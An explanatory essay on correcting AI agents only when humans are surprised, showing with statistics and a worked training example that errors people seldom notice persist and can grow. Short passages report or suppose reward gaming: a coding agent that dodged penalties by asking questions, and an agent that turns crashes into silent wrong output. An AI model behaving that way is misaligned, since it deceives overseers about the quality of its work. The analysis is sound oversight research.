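# When human surprise is the only signal that an AI agent erred

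## What it means to correct an agent only when someone is surprised

An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code, sending messages or moving a robot arm. Under surprise-based correction, people step in only when something surprises them, instead of checking each action. They might interrupt the agent, take over the controls, undo an edit, complain or click a thumbs-down button. Such a reaction is a correction if the agent's training or instructions treat it as a sign of error. Silence is the absence of a correction. Many training methods treat it as approval, so errors that nobody notices are recorded as good work.

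Suppose a gym's developer asks a coding agent for two functions. The first should merge overlapping class times, but it crashes whenever it runs. The developer sends the error message to the agent, which fixes the function. The second should total each member's charges. It runs and passes its tests, but it ignores refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who paid $40 and got $40 back still shows a total of $40. The developer accepts it. The crash is a visible error because running the code reveals it. The refund bug is a silent error because the code seems to work, and a person finds the bug only by looking for it, for instance by testing a charge together with an equal refund. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the same refund defect in a task for programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

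### The chain from error to correction

The refund bug leads to a correction only if somebody can see it, pays attention to it, expects something different, notices the mismatch, judges it to be an error, and acts on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe similar steps in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They divide monitoring into the availability, detection and interpretation of information, then ask whether the overseer can intervene and whether a workable intervention exists. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of research on robot failures, also describes a similar sequence, in which a blockage at one stage can hold up later stages.

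Many errors never become visible in time. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through the command line, describes an agent that tried to move into a project folder at its second step. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent went on to build a website in the wrong place. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the version-control program git returned an error. Until then, anyone watching the screen would have seen an agent that seemed to be making progress. Code can also run to the end and still produce a wrong answer. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a test on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, between 21 and 65 per cent of the answers from code that ran were silently wrong, depending on the experimental condition.

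A visible sign helps only if someone looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Warning lights on a robot likewise don't help an operator who is busy with another screen.

An expectation violation is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, whether or not the person notices it. If a developer has never thought about refunds, the wrong total violates no expectation. A developer who knows that refunds should lower the total may still scroll past the wrong figure in a table of two hundred members. This developer's expectation is violated, but there is no surprise, because surprise is a person's reaction to noticing the violation. Gaube and colleagues trace failures of detection to poor interfaces, too little viewing time, and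 shortfalls in attention, motivation or training.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a surprise. The review of robot failures describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. Players thought the robot had malfunctioned when it declared a gesture it had not made, but thought it was cheating deliberately when it changed its gesture. Our developer might see an odd total and decide that the member must have bought something else.

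Intervening also takes effort. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models a person who tends to take over from a robot only when their own action looks better than the one they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort. People who cannot fix a failure themselves need enough motivation to tell someone who can, and a small annoyance may not be enough.

The noticing probability, h, is the chance that an error of a given type gets through all six steps and leads to a correction. If each step had a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, h would be about 0.53, and nearly half of such errors would pass as good work.

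### Surprise without error, error without surprise

Surprise also strikes when nothing is wrong. Crossing the two questions, whether the agent erred and whether anyone was surprised, gives four cases:

| | The agent was wrong | The agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is surprised** | A function crashes, and the developer sends it back. | The agent edits a file that the developer thought was finished, because the file contains a real bug. The developer undoes the edit. |
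| **Nobody is surprised** | The billing function ignores refunds, and the developer accepts it. | A function sorts a list as requested, and the developer accepts it. |

Undoing the good edit is a false alarm, a correction of behaviour that was right. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. Someone who steps in on weak evidence tends to miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

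Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured how often people correct a robot that is about to succeed and how often they let one fail. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements of coloured shapes, and could push the arm towards a different hole at any time. Half had a good robot, whose planned motion would succeed in 75 per cent of trials, and half had a poor one, whose planned motion would succeed in 25 per cent. People corrected 9.8 per cent of the good robot's successful motions, against 2.0 per cent for the poor robot. They let 2.8 per cent of the good robot's failures pass, against 11.3 per cent for the poor robot. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt, which would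 mean that the same error surprises people when the competent robot makes it but not when the clumsy one does. These participants had only one robot to watch, believed that their pay depended on its success, and could see the errors plainly, so people probably miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues argue that missed errors harm learning more than false alarms do. A person who needlessly grabs a robot's arm still shows the robot what the task requires, but an uncorrected failure can teach it that failing is correct. The argument is weaker for a thumbs-down, which doesn't show the agent what to do. An agent that gets one for fixing a real bug may learn to leave such bugs alone.

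### How reactions become training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes many trials and a clear rule for scoring them. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot learning to load a dishwasher, where both are hard to get.

Learning from human feedback replaces the written rule with people's judgements. Usually, people rate outputs or pick the better of two, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Companies can also collect these judgements from ordinary use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training a code-suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject; the model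 handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), from the same company, describes turning users' responses to the coding agent Composer into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Its measures of progress include how often an edit stays in the codebase and how often a user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and the refund bug would score well on both, at least until someone checked the accounts.

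In learning from corrections, a person watches the agent work and steps in to correct it. This addresses a weakness of imitation learning, in which a robot copies complete demonstrations. Small inaccuracies lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it does even worse. A supervisor can guide the robot in those situations, for instance by taking hold of its arm and leading it back. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), some methods treat such a correction as an incremental improvement on the robot's current behaviour, and someone who has made a correction may assume the robot will not repeat the mistake.

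Some methods train only on the stretches where the person had control, while others also use the person's silence the rest of the time. *RLIF* (2023) trains on the person's decisions about when to step in, giving each intervention a negative reward and every other moment zero. Korkmaz and Bıyık write that when people choose not to intervene, the robot's actions were "already good enough". But their mathematical model also allows for people staying silent because stepping in takes too much effort, or because they expected the robot to do better than it then did. The gym's agent would go on handling refunds the same way if its training ignored silence, and that behavior would be reinforced if its training counted silence as approval.

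### Relying on surprise, and the case for it

Few arrangements for correcting an agent depend on surprise alone, but many depend on it partly. People who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can let it run and interrupt it when they dislike what they see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in about a fifth, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. A training method that scored every interruption as an error would penalise the agent for these interruptions too.

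Whether a supervisor takes over from a robot depends on what the supervisor can easily see. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and found that the robot made less progress just before takeovers than at other times. A stalled robot is easier to spot than one moving briskly towards the wrong shelf. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. With thumbs-down buttons and bug reports, noticing an error depends even more on chance, because nobody has the job of watching.

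The alternative is systematic review, in which a person checks every action. Under Claude Code's default settings, for example, the user must approve each action manually. The user sees every action, whether or not it looks odd, but this review does not give them an expectation about refunds, and it may not hold their attention for long. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Still, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity by people assigned to it, and waiting for a surprise barely meets that definition.

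People who defend correcting an agent only when something surprises them start from how much attention closer supervision takes. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that taking the controls only when a robot is doing something wrong, or is about to, is far more convenient than steering it through full demonstrations. The argument is stronger for agents that write code or handle office work, because a person who checks everything might as well have done the job. Even Dissanayake and colleagues, who study how oversight fails, grant that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

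Surprise also reveals errors that no one thought to put on a checklist. Developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues want people to watch it. Someone who sees a robot arm swing towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter will stop it without needing a rule about jars, and may well let it continue if the jar is plastic. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly for training Composer on real use. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, they argue, but real users with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report. One of their own examples does not fit this argument well. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it did not write. The company caught this through its own monitoring and mentions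 no complaints.

The defence is strongest where errors are visible and easy to undo. A developer loses only a few minutes to a crash. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, again based on Claude's classification. On that estimate, most mistakes could be corrected later. But people can only reverse errors they know about. The gym could repair its billing function in a minute, but the function will keep overstating what members owe until one of them reads a statement closely.

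## Theory: what a learner infers when unnoticed errors look like successes

The gym's agent will keep ignoring refunds as long as nobody reacts. To calculate how far a count of reactions can be from the true number of errors, let pₑ be the share of the agent's actions that contain an error of type e, and let hₑ be the probability that a person notices an error of that type.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions. In 100 of them it makes a visible error, such as a crash, and in another 100 it makes a silent error, such as the refund bug. The other 800 are correct. The developer corrects 80 per cent of the visible errors and 5 per cent of the silent ones, and never corrects work that was right. These correction rates are invented, but researchers have measured real ones in experiments where people supervise robots and AI systems. The developer makes 80 + 5 = 85 corrections, so anyone who estimates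 the agent's error rate from corrections will get 8.5 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

The 915 actions that drew no reaction contain 20 visible errors and 95 silent ones, so 115 of them, or 12.6 per cent, are wrong. The lack of a reaction is some evidence that an action was right, since 20 per cent of all actions are wrong. But all of the improvement comes from the visible errors. Silent errors make up 10 per cent of all actions and 10.4 per cent of those that drew no reaction, because the developer corrected most of the crashes but few of the refund bugs.

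### Five corrections, or a hundred errors

In N actions, the developer can expect to make N × pₑ × hₑ corrections of type e. Someone who sees only the corrections can estimate the product of pₑ and hₑ but neither number alone. If the developer corrects billing code five times in 1,000 actions, the agent may have made five billing errors, all of which the developer caught (pₑ = 0.005, hₑ = 1), or a hundred, of which the developer caught one in twenty (pₑ = 0.1, hₑ = 0.05).

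More data of the same sort doesn't help separate p from h. If each error occurs and gets noticed independently of the others, the chance of any particular series of corrections depends only on the product of p and h. Statisticians say that p and h are not identifiable from such data. After a million actions and 5,000 billing corrections, the agent could still have made 5,000 billing errors or 100,000.

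Without false alarms, the 85 corrections in the example mean that the agent got at least 85 actions wrong, though they are also consistent with it getting all 1,000 wrong. With false alarms, even this minimum no longer holds. If the developer corrects right actions at a rate f, the expected share of corrected actions is ph + (1 − p)f, so an agent that never errs would also receive 85 corrections on average if f were 8.5 per cent.

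Comparisons between types of error are ambiguous in the same way. The agent makes as many billing errors as crashes, but crashes are corrected sixteen times as often, so a team that set its priorities by complaints would put nearly all its effort into crashes. Changes over time are also ambiguous. If corrections drop from 85 to about 43 the next month, the agent may have halved its errors, or the developer may have become half as likely to notice them. A fall in dissatisfied follow-ups to the coding agent Composer would have the same two possible explanations. Telling them apart requires measuring p or h another way, for instance with random audits or seeded errors.

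### Data that go missing because of what they would show

Every action is either right or wrong, but the learner is told which only when a human corrects it. Without a correction, that value is missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when a statistician can ignore the reasons values are missing. According to *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018), Rubin paired the data with a second list that marks each value as observed or missing, and modeled the probabilities of those marks as well.

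*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the resulting categories with the example of a weighing scale. Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when the scale's batteries run out. They are missing at random if the chance differs only between groups defined by the observed data, as when the scale fails more often on soft surfaces but the surface was recorded each time. Otherwise they are missing not at random. For example, the scale may fail more often on heavy objects, so the average recorded weight is too low.

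Surprise-based correction resembles a scale that fails on heavy objects, because whether a measurement is missing depends on what it would have shown. Whether the developer labels an action as right or wrong depends on whether it was wrong and how easy the mistake was to see, and neither fact is recorded for the unlabeled actions. If the developer instead checked and labeled a random half of Monday's actions and a random tenth of those from other days, an action's chance of going unlabeled would depend only on the day, which is in the log.

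According to Rubin, a statistician can ignore the missing-data process in likelihood or Bayesian inference if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are "distinct" from the ones to be estimated. Surprise-based correction fails the first condition and probably the second, since a developer who has just dealt with several crashes may start to look harder for errors, which ties h to p. In the example, ignoring the process by dropping the blanks leaves 85 actions, all of them wrong, for an absurd error rate of 100 per cent. Filling every blank with "right" gives 8.5 per cent, which is too low.

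*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests handling data missing not at random by finding out more about why values are missing or by running what-if analyses. In the example, a what-if analysis might hold the 100 visible errors fixed and vary h, the probability that someone notices a silent error. If h is 0.10, five corrections imply 50 silent errors and a true error rate of 15 per cent. If h is 0.02, they imply 250 silent errors and a rate of 35 per cent. The estimated error rate therefore depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured. The analysis also leaves out any type of error that people never notice, because that type produces no corrections.

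### Learning only from what someone checks

A developer who opens only the work that looks suspicious finds out only whether that work is correct. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied this kind of one-sided feedback. Apples arrive one at a time, some of them rotten, and a learner must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only if it tastes it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filters as an example. Users often don't check mail marked as spam, so the filter gets feedback only on the mail it lets through.

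For the developer, checking an action is like tasting an apple, and accepting it unchecked is like discarding the apple untasted. A developer who checks an action finds out at once if the check was unnecessary, but one who accepts a wrong action unchecked does not find out right away.

Suppose a learner that is told the right answer after every decision makes at most M₊ needless checks and M₋ wrong acceptances. As Raman and colleagues recount, the 2000 paper shows how to convert it into a learner that is told the right answer only after a check and makes, on average, at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) mistakes in T rounds.

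The square root comes from balancing wasted checks against missed errors. Suppose the developer checks each innocent-looking action with a small probability q. This wastes at most qT checks on average. Each mistaken idea about what is safe to accept lets through about 1/q errors before a check exposes it, so about M₋/q errors get through in all. The sum of wasted checks and missed errors is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋). With 1,000 actions and M₋ = 10, the developer should check a tenth of the innocent-looking work. Counting each wasted check as a mistake, the expected total is then at most 200 mistakes, compared with at most 10 under full feedback. The theoretical case for random audits is that without them (q = 0), the developer never discovers a mistaken idea about innocent-looking work, and the errors it lets through grow in proportion to the number of actions.

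Raman and colleagues show that the harm from one-sided feedback depends on what the learner has to find. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many kinds of action is wrong. A learner who always hears the truth finds it after a single mistake. A learner who hears the truth only after a check must keep checking actions that look fine, and the mistakes grow with √T. If instead every kind of action is wrong except one, the learner can check everything and waste at most one check before finding the exception. One-sided feedback therefore does more harm when errors are rare, as they usually are for someone supervising a competent agent.

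*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the choice as a trade-off between accuracy now and information later. The checks don't always have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable learner that uses no randomness and whose mistakes grow only slightly faster than √T. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also picks which item to consider next, as a reviewer might pick entries from an agent's log.

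The square-root bound assumes that one of a set of rules known to the learner in advance separates right from wrong without exception, and that a check always reveals the truth. The assumption about checks is optimistic for software, since a developer can read the whole billing function and still not think of refunds. Also, unlike the apple taster, who chooses when to get feedback, an agent under surprise-based correction has to wait until a person happens to react.

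### Five rounds of learning

So far the agent's behaviour has stayed fixed. Now it learns from a reward of −1 for each correction and 0 for each silence, the scheme used in *RLIF*. A behaviour with noticing probability h then earns −h on average. Each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by exp(−h), which is 0.45 for the visible errors, 0.95 for the silent ones and 1 for correct actions, and then divides all the shares by their sum so that they add up to 100 per cent again.

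Reinforcement learning uses this simple rule. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm, takes exactly this form when the agent keeps a separate adjustable score for each action in each situation. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) derives the same rule as the step that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current behaviour. The example sets the learning rate, which scales the exponent, to 1.

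In the first round, the shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent become 80, 4.5 and 9.5, which add up to 94. Dividing by 0.94 gives 85.1, 4.8 and 10.1 per cent. Five rounds go as follows, per 1,000 actions:

| Rounds of training | Correct actions | Visible errors | Silent errors | All errors | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 85 |
| 1 | 851 | 48 | 101 | 149 | 43 |
| 2 | 878 | 22 | 99 | 122 | 23 |
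| 3 | 894 | 10 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| 4 | 903 | 5 | 92 | 97 | 8 |
| 5 | 909 | 2 | 89 | 91 | 6 |

Corrections fall from 8.5 per cent of actions to 0.6 per cent, which makes the agent look fourteen times as reliable. Its true error rate falls only from 20 per cent to 9 per cent, and 98 per cent of the remaining errors are silent. The drop in corrections gives the developer good reason to relax, but the errors still in the code are the ones a relaxed developer is least likely to find.

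Silent errors become slightly more common in the first round, although the developer corrects some of them. Roughly speaking, a behaviour becomes more common when its penalty is smaller than the average penalty, and at the start the developer corrects 8.5 per cent of all actions but only 5 per cent of silent errors. Once most of the crashes are gone, the average falls below 5 per cent and silent errors start to become less common. Visible errors drop below 1 per cent of actions in the fourth round, while silent errors take 51 rounds to fall that far. An error that nobody ever notices would settle at about 11 per cent of actions, a little above where it started.

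Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this effect in general terms. They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population, also applies to reinforcement learning. If the trait itself doesn't change, the change in its share equals the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. In the first round of the example, training multiplies the share of silent errors by 1.012, so they rise from 10 per cent to 10.12 per cent. A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't favour it directly, as long as it tends to appear in outputs that score well.

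Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion after one of the three training runs in which suggestions were right 50 per cent of the time, and after two of the three runs at both 75 and 90 per cent. It hardly followed wrong suggestions when the suggestions in training had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time. On average across runs, the equation's estimate came within 0.016 of the measured change.

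This experiment checked correctness automatically, with no human supervisor who could miss errors, so it supports the mechanism but not the numbers in the table. The equation is true by definition for a fixed trait. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for past changes and do not claim that it forecasts future ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

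The table also assumes that noticing probabilities stay the same from round to round, that every correction carries the same penalty, that the developer never corrects good work, and that each behaviour rises or falls independently. In a real model, behaviours share parameters, so training against crashes could also change how often silent errors occur. It might make the agent more careful in general, and silent errors would then fall faster than in the table. Or the agent might learn to write code that catches a failure and carries on with an empty result, which would end the crash and satisfy the developer but turn a visible error into a silent one.

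### When good but unusual work loses out

False alarms make matters worse. Suppose that 100 of the 800 correct actions are unusual, such as fixing a bug in a file that seemed finished, and that the developer corrects 20 per cent of them. After five rounds, unusual correct actions have fallen from 100 to 45, but silent errors only from 100 to 95. The ratio of silent errors to unusual correct actions is multiplied by exp(f − h) in every round, so it rises whenever the false-alarm rate f is larger than h. A false-alarm rate of 6 per cent would be enough, though the process would take much longer.

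In that example, routine correct work displaces both behaviours. If the agent has no routine option, the error can become its main behaviour. Suppose the agent can treat a refund in only two ways. Subtracting it is right but puts a negative line on the member's statement, which looks odd, and the developer undoes it 20 per cent of the time. Ignoring it is wrong but looks normal, and the developer corrects it only 5 per cent of the time. Because of this difference in feedback, an agent that starts by choosing each option half the time will ignore refunds in 68 per cent of cases after five rounds and in 95 per cent after twenty.

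This result holds only if corrections penalise the agent without showing it what to do, as a thumbs-down does. People must also be less likely to notice an error than to mistake good work for one. The robot-arm experiment of Wang and colleagues did not meet this second condition, because its errors were easy to see.

### How algorithms treat silence

The scheme in the table ranks silence above a correction, so in effect it treats silence as approval. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) notes that methods of this kind assume the interventions are informative enough to single out the desired behaviour. In its tests of emergency stops, where the supervisor can halt the robot but can't show it anything, *RLIF* does well when the stops are highly informative and gets worse as they become less so. The paper explains this geometrically. Each way of behaving corresponds to a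 point in a many-sided solid, and the ways that never provoke an intervention make up one face of it. Training can push the agent onto that face, but interventions give no reason to prefer one point on it to another. If the developer reacts only to crashes and failed tests, a billing function that subtracts refunds and one that ignores them both lie on that face.

Another option, which sounds more cautious, is to treat silence as no information. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH, an algorithm that does this. It adjusts an agent's behaviour in proportion to the trainer's feedback, so it changes nothing when the trainer gives none.

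In the worked example, an agent that skips the update after a silence drifts, on average, exactly as it would if silence earned an explicit reward of zero. Each correction lowers the share of the behaviour that drew it, and the other shares rise because the total must stay at 100 per cent. A reward of +1 for silence would only double the speed of the drift, since adding the same amount to every behaviour's reward cancels out when the shares are renormalised. The bias comes from correcting some errors more often than others, however the designer labels silence.

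Under GRPO, the training method Soubki and colleagues used in their experiments, an agent also learns nothing when the person is silent about every attempt. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so if every attempt gets the same score, the group has no effect. If all eight attempts at a billing function ignored refunds, and the developer had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each error, there would be a 66 per cent chance that the developer corrected none of them and the agent learned nothing. Silence is excluded from training entirely only when the method copies just the stretches where a person had control.

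A third approach is to work out what a particular trainer's silence means. MacGlashan and colleagues describe one such algorithm, Loftin and colleagues' SABL, which estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. If a trainer praises 80 per cent of right actions and criticises 20 per cent of wrong ones, silence is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so it is evidence of an error. Our developer never praises anything and corrects four-fifths of the crashes. If a crash is the only possible error, this developer's silence is five times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so it is evidence that the action was right. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues tested different interpretations of silence with human teachers of a Pac-Man agent.

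Knowing a trainer's habits helps only if they are the same for every kind of error. The developer notices 85 of 200 errors, or 42.5 per cent. A learner that used this rate for every error would multiply the odds of an error by 0.575 after each silence. This is right for one action chosen at random, where the odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 7, a probability of 12.6 per cent, as before. But if the agent handled refunds the same way ten times and heard nothing, the learner would conclude that the odds of a mistake had fallen by a factor of about 250. The correct multiplier for a silent error is 0.95 per silence, which reduces the odds by only two-fifths after ten silences.

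The learner would therefore need a separate noticing probability, hₑ, for each type of error. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) uses such probabilities to generate videos of people slipping up in tasks such as making a latte or fitting a bicycle wheel. The simulated person's chance of noticing a mistake depends on the type of mistake and the stage of the task, then rises or falls with factors such as the mistake's severity and the mental load of the step. Loginova and Keller set the base probabilities by hand, so their model shows a form hₑ could take but doesn't measure it. For an agent's silent errors, the learner can't get these probabilities from corrections either, because corrections reveal only the product of p and h.

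Silence also reflects the person's opinion of the robot because, as Korkmaz and Bıyık point out, the person has to decide before seeing the robot move whether to step in. That opinion changes with experience.

### Errors that people come to expect

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what they have come to expect of the agent. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green squares. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

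After every step, participants moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (50), with zero marked as doing nothing. The dog was scripted to behave according to its label in the first two of three runs and to take the alright route in the third. All participants therefore judged the same first step in the last run, and only their past experience of the dog differed. Those who had watched a bad dog gave the step an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 for those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 for those who had watched a good dog. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

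MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, a policy being the agent's current way of choosing actions. They propose that it follows the advantage function. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes this function as the gain from an action relative to the average action taken in that situation. COACH builds on this idea and, if trainers do give such feedback, converges to behaviour that no small change would improve. One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

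The same idea implies that an error draws weaker criticism as it becomes more habitual. Suppose handling a refund correctly is worth 1, ignoring it is worth 0, and the agent ignores a share q of refunds. Its average performance is then 1 − q. Measured against this average, ignoring a refund scores −(1 − q) and handling it correctly scores q. If the agent ignores 10 per cent of refunds, each mistake draws strong criticism of −0.9. At 95 per cent, the criticism shrinks to −0.05. This equals the average penalty for a silent error in the worked example, even though the developer may see the mistake clearly here. An agent that always ignores refunds draws no criticism, because it is doing what people expect.

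A trainer who also gives praise can still break the habit. If q is the error's frequency, the trainer penalises an error by 1 − q and rewards the occasional correctly handled refund with q. The gap between the feedback for right and wrong is then q + (1 − q) = 1, however strong the habit. Under surprise-based correction, the trainer meets a correct refund with silence, worth zero. The gap shrinks to 1 − q, so the agent learns less from an error the more common it is. The problem is worse if the developer reacts only when an action falls short of expectations by more than 0.2, because an error that the agent makes more than 80 per cent of the time then draws no corrections, and training never reduces it.

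The dog experiment doesn't confirm this last step. If feedback followed the advantage function exactly, a dog that always took the alright route should have received a rating near zero for taking it again. Instead, it received the harshest average rating of the three. But participants had seen the better route, were told to train for speed, had watched only two earlier runs and had to rate every step. None of this applies to a developer who has worked with the same billing function for a year and reacts only when something seems off. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, though fatigue could also explain that.

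Someone who assumes that a robot won't repeat a corrected mistake, however, should find the first repeat more surprising than the original. The habit argument applies only after the error has recurred so often that the person no longer expects the robot to get it right. This may happen sooner with robots that learn in batches, because they keep making a corrected mistake until the next update. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* notes that the person also gets fewer signs of what such a robot has learned.

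## Experiments on surprise, and on machines that learn from it

In the worked example, the developer corrects 80 per cent of crashes but only 5 per cent of refund bugs. Such a gap is plausible because psychologists have found that some errors surprise people far less than others, even when people know enough to spot them.

### From mismatch to surprise

Meyer, Reisenzein and Schützwohl published an influential model of surprise in 1997, and *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews the evidence for it. The model starts from schemas, which are people's organised beliefs about how objects, events and situations normally are. A developer's schema for a billing page might include a column of names, a column of dollar amounts and a rough idea of how large those amounts should be.

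According to the model, an unconscious process continuously compares the active schemas with whatever the person perceives or learns. The larger the conflict between them, the stronger the signal it produces. If the signal passes a threshold, it interrupts what the person is doing, draws attention to the event and becomes conscious as a feeling of surprise. The person then checks that they saw the event correctly, looks for a cause, and works out whether it affects them and whether they need to act. How thoroughly they do this depends on how hard it is, how much time they have and what they expect to gain. They may then revise the schema, so that similar events surprise them less in future.

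Reisenzein and colleagues argue that people who made no prediction beforehand can still derive an expectation from background knowledge after the event. A developer who never predicted a member's total may still be surprised by a total of $40 after remembering that the member got the money back, but something has to remind the developer of the refund.

Psychologists have also proposed formulas for how strong surprise will be. The simplest sets surprise at an outcome A to 1 − P(A), where P(A) is the probability the person gave it. Another, the contrast model, also uses the probability of M, the most likely alternative, and sets surprise to log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A)). Suppose one developer is 95 per cent sure that a refunded member's total will be $0 and gives the remaining 5 per cent to $40. If the total is $40, this developer's surprise is 0.95 by the simple formula and 0.93 by the contrast model.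 A second developer has no idea what the total should be and considers twenty amounts equally likely, including $0 and $40. For the same $40 total, the simple formula again gives 0.95, but the contrast model gives zero because $40 was no less likely than any other amount.

The contrast model is more believable here, since people aren't surprised by every figure in a column of unfamiliar totals. Reisenzein and colleagues report that the simple formula fits people's ratings very well when they have only two outcomes in mind, such as winning or losing a lottery, and that the contrast model fits reasonably well in several situations with more outcomes. If the contrast model is right, a reviewer with only a vague idea of the right answer will feel little surprise at a wrong one.

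### Changing the display without warning

The standard experiment on surprise builds up an expectation and then breaks it. In *An experimental analysis of surprise* (1991), Meyer, Niepel and colleagues showed people two words on a screen, one above the other. A dot appeared briefly above or below the words, and participants pressed one of two keys to show where it was, a task that didn't involve the words. For the first 29 trials, both words were black on white. In trial 30, without warning, one was white on black. A control group had seen a white-on-black word in every trial, so this display was familiar to them.

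The researchers measured how long people took to press the key, how surprised they said they were, and whether they recalled the words in an unannounced memory test. People who had never seen a white-on-black word responded more slowly and reported surprise. Most of them remembered the odd word, while most of the control group did not.

Schützwohl (1997), in *Surprise and Schema Strength*, varied how long people had to get used to the normal display before one word in it changed. The change came in trial 3, 13, 23 or 33 and delayed the key press by 30, 157, 269 and 245 milliseconds respectively. People who saw the change rated their surprise at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 8, against 1.1 in the control groups. They recalled the changed word in 39 per cent of cases and the ordinary word next to it in 8 per cent. But when asked straight afterwards in a questionnaire whether anything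 unexpected had appeared, only 51 of 62 mentioned the changed word, although it had been in front of them for three seconds.

In a second experiment with 80 students, Schützwohl kept showing a white-on-black word for nine more trials after the change. Responses returned to their normal speed on the next trial, after a single exposure to the new display. When the last trial went back to two black-on-white words, there was no delay, and only one student described the switch as unexpected.

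This adjustment is much faster than in the theoretical argument about habitual errors, where a developer gets used to a billing function over a year. It also shows a weakness of judging an agent by schemas, which describe what usually happens, and that may differ from what ought to happen. Still, a white-on-black word is harmless, and the students had no reason to think it was wrong. A developer who knows that refunds should lower the total can keep objecting to the wrong total however often it appears.

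The timing of the questionnaire also mattered. In the second experiment, students answered it only at the end. Among those who had seen the change in trial 3, 35 per cent now called it unexpected, compared with at least 85 per cent in each of the other groups. Schützwohl suggests that by then these students had seen many more changed displays than normal ones, so the change no longer seemed unusual. If the same happens to people who use agents, a feedback form at the end of a long session will miss errors that the agent made early and kept repeating.

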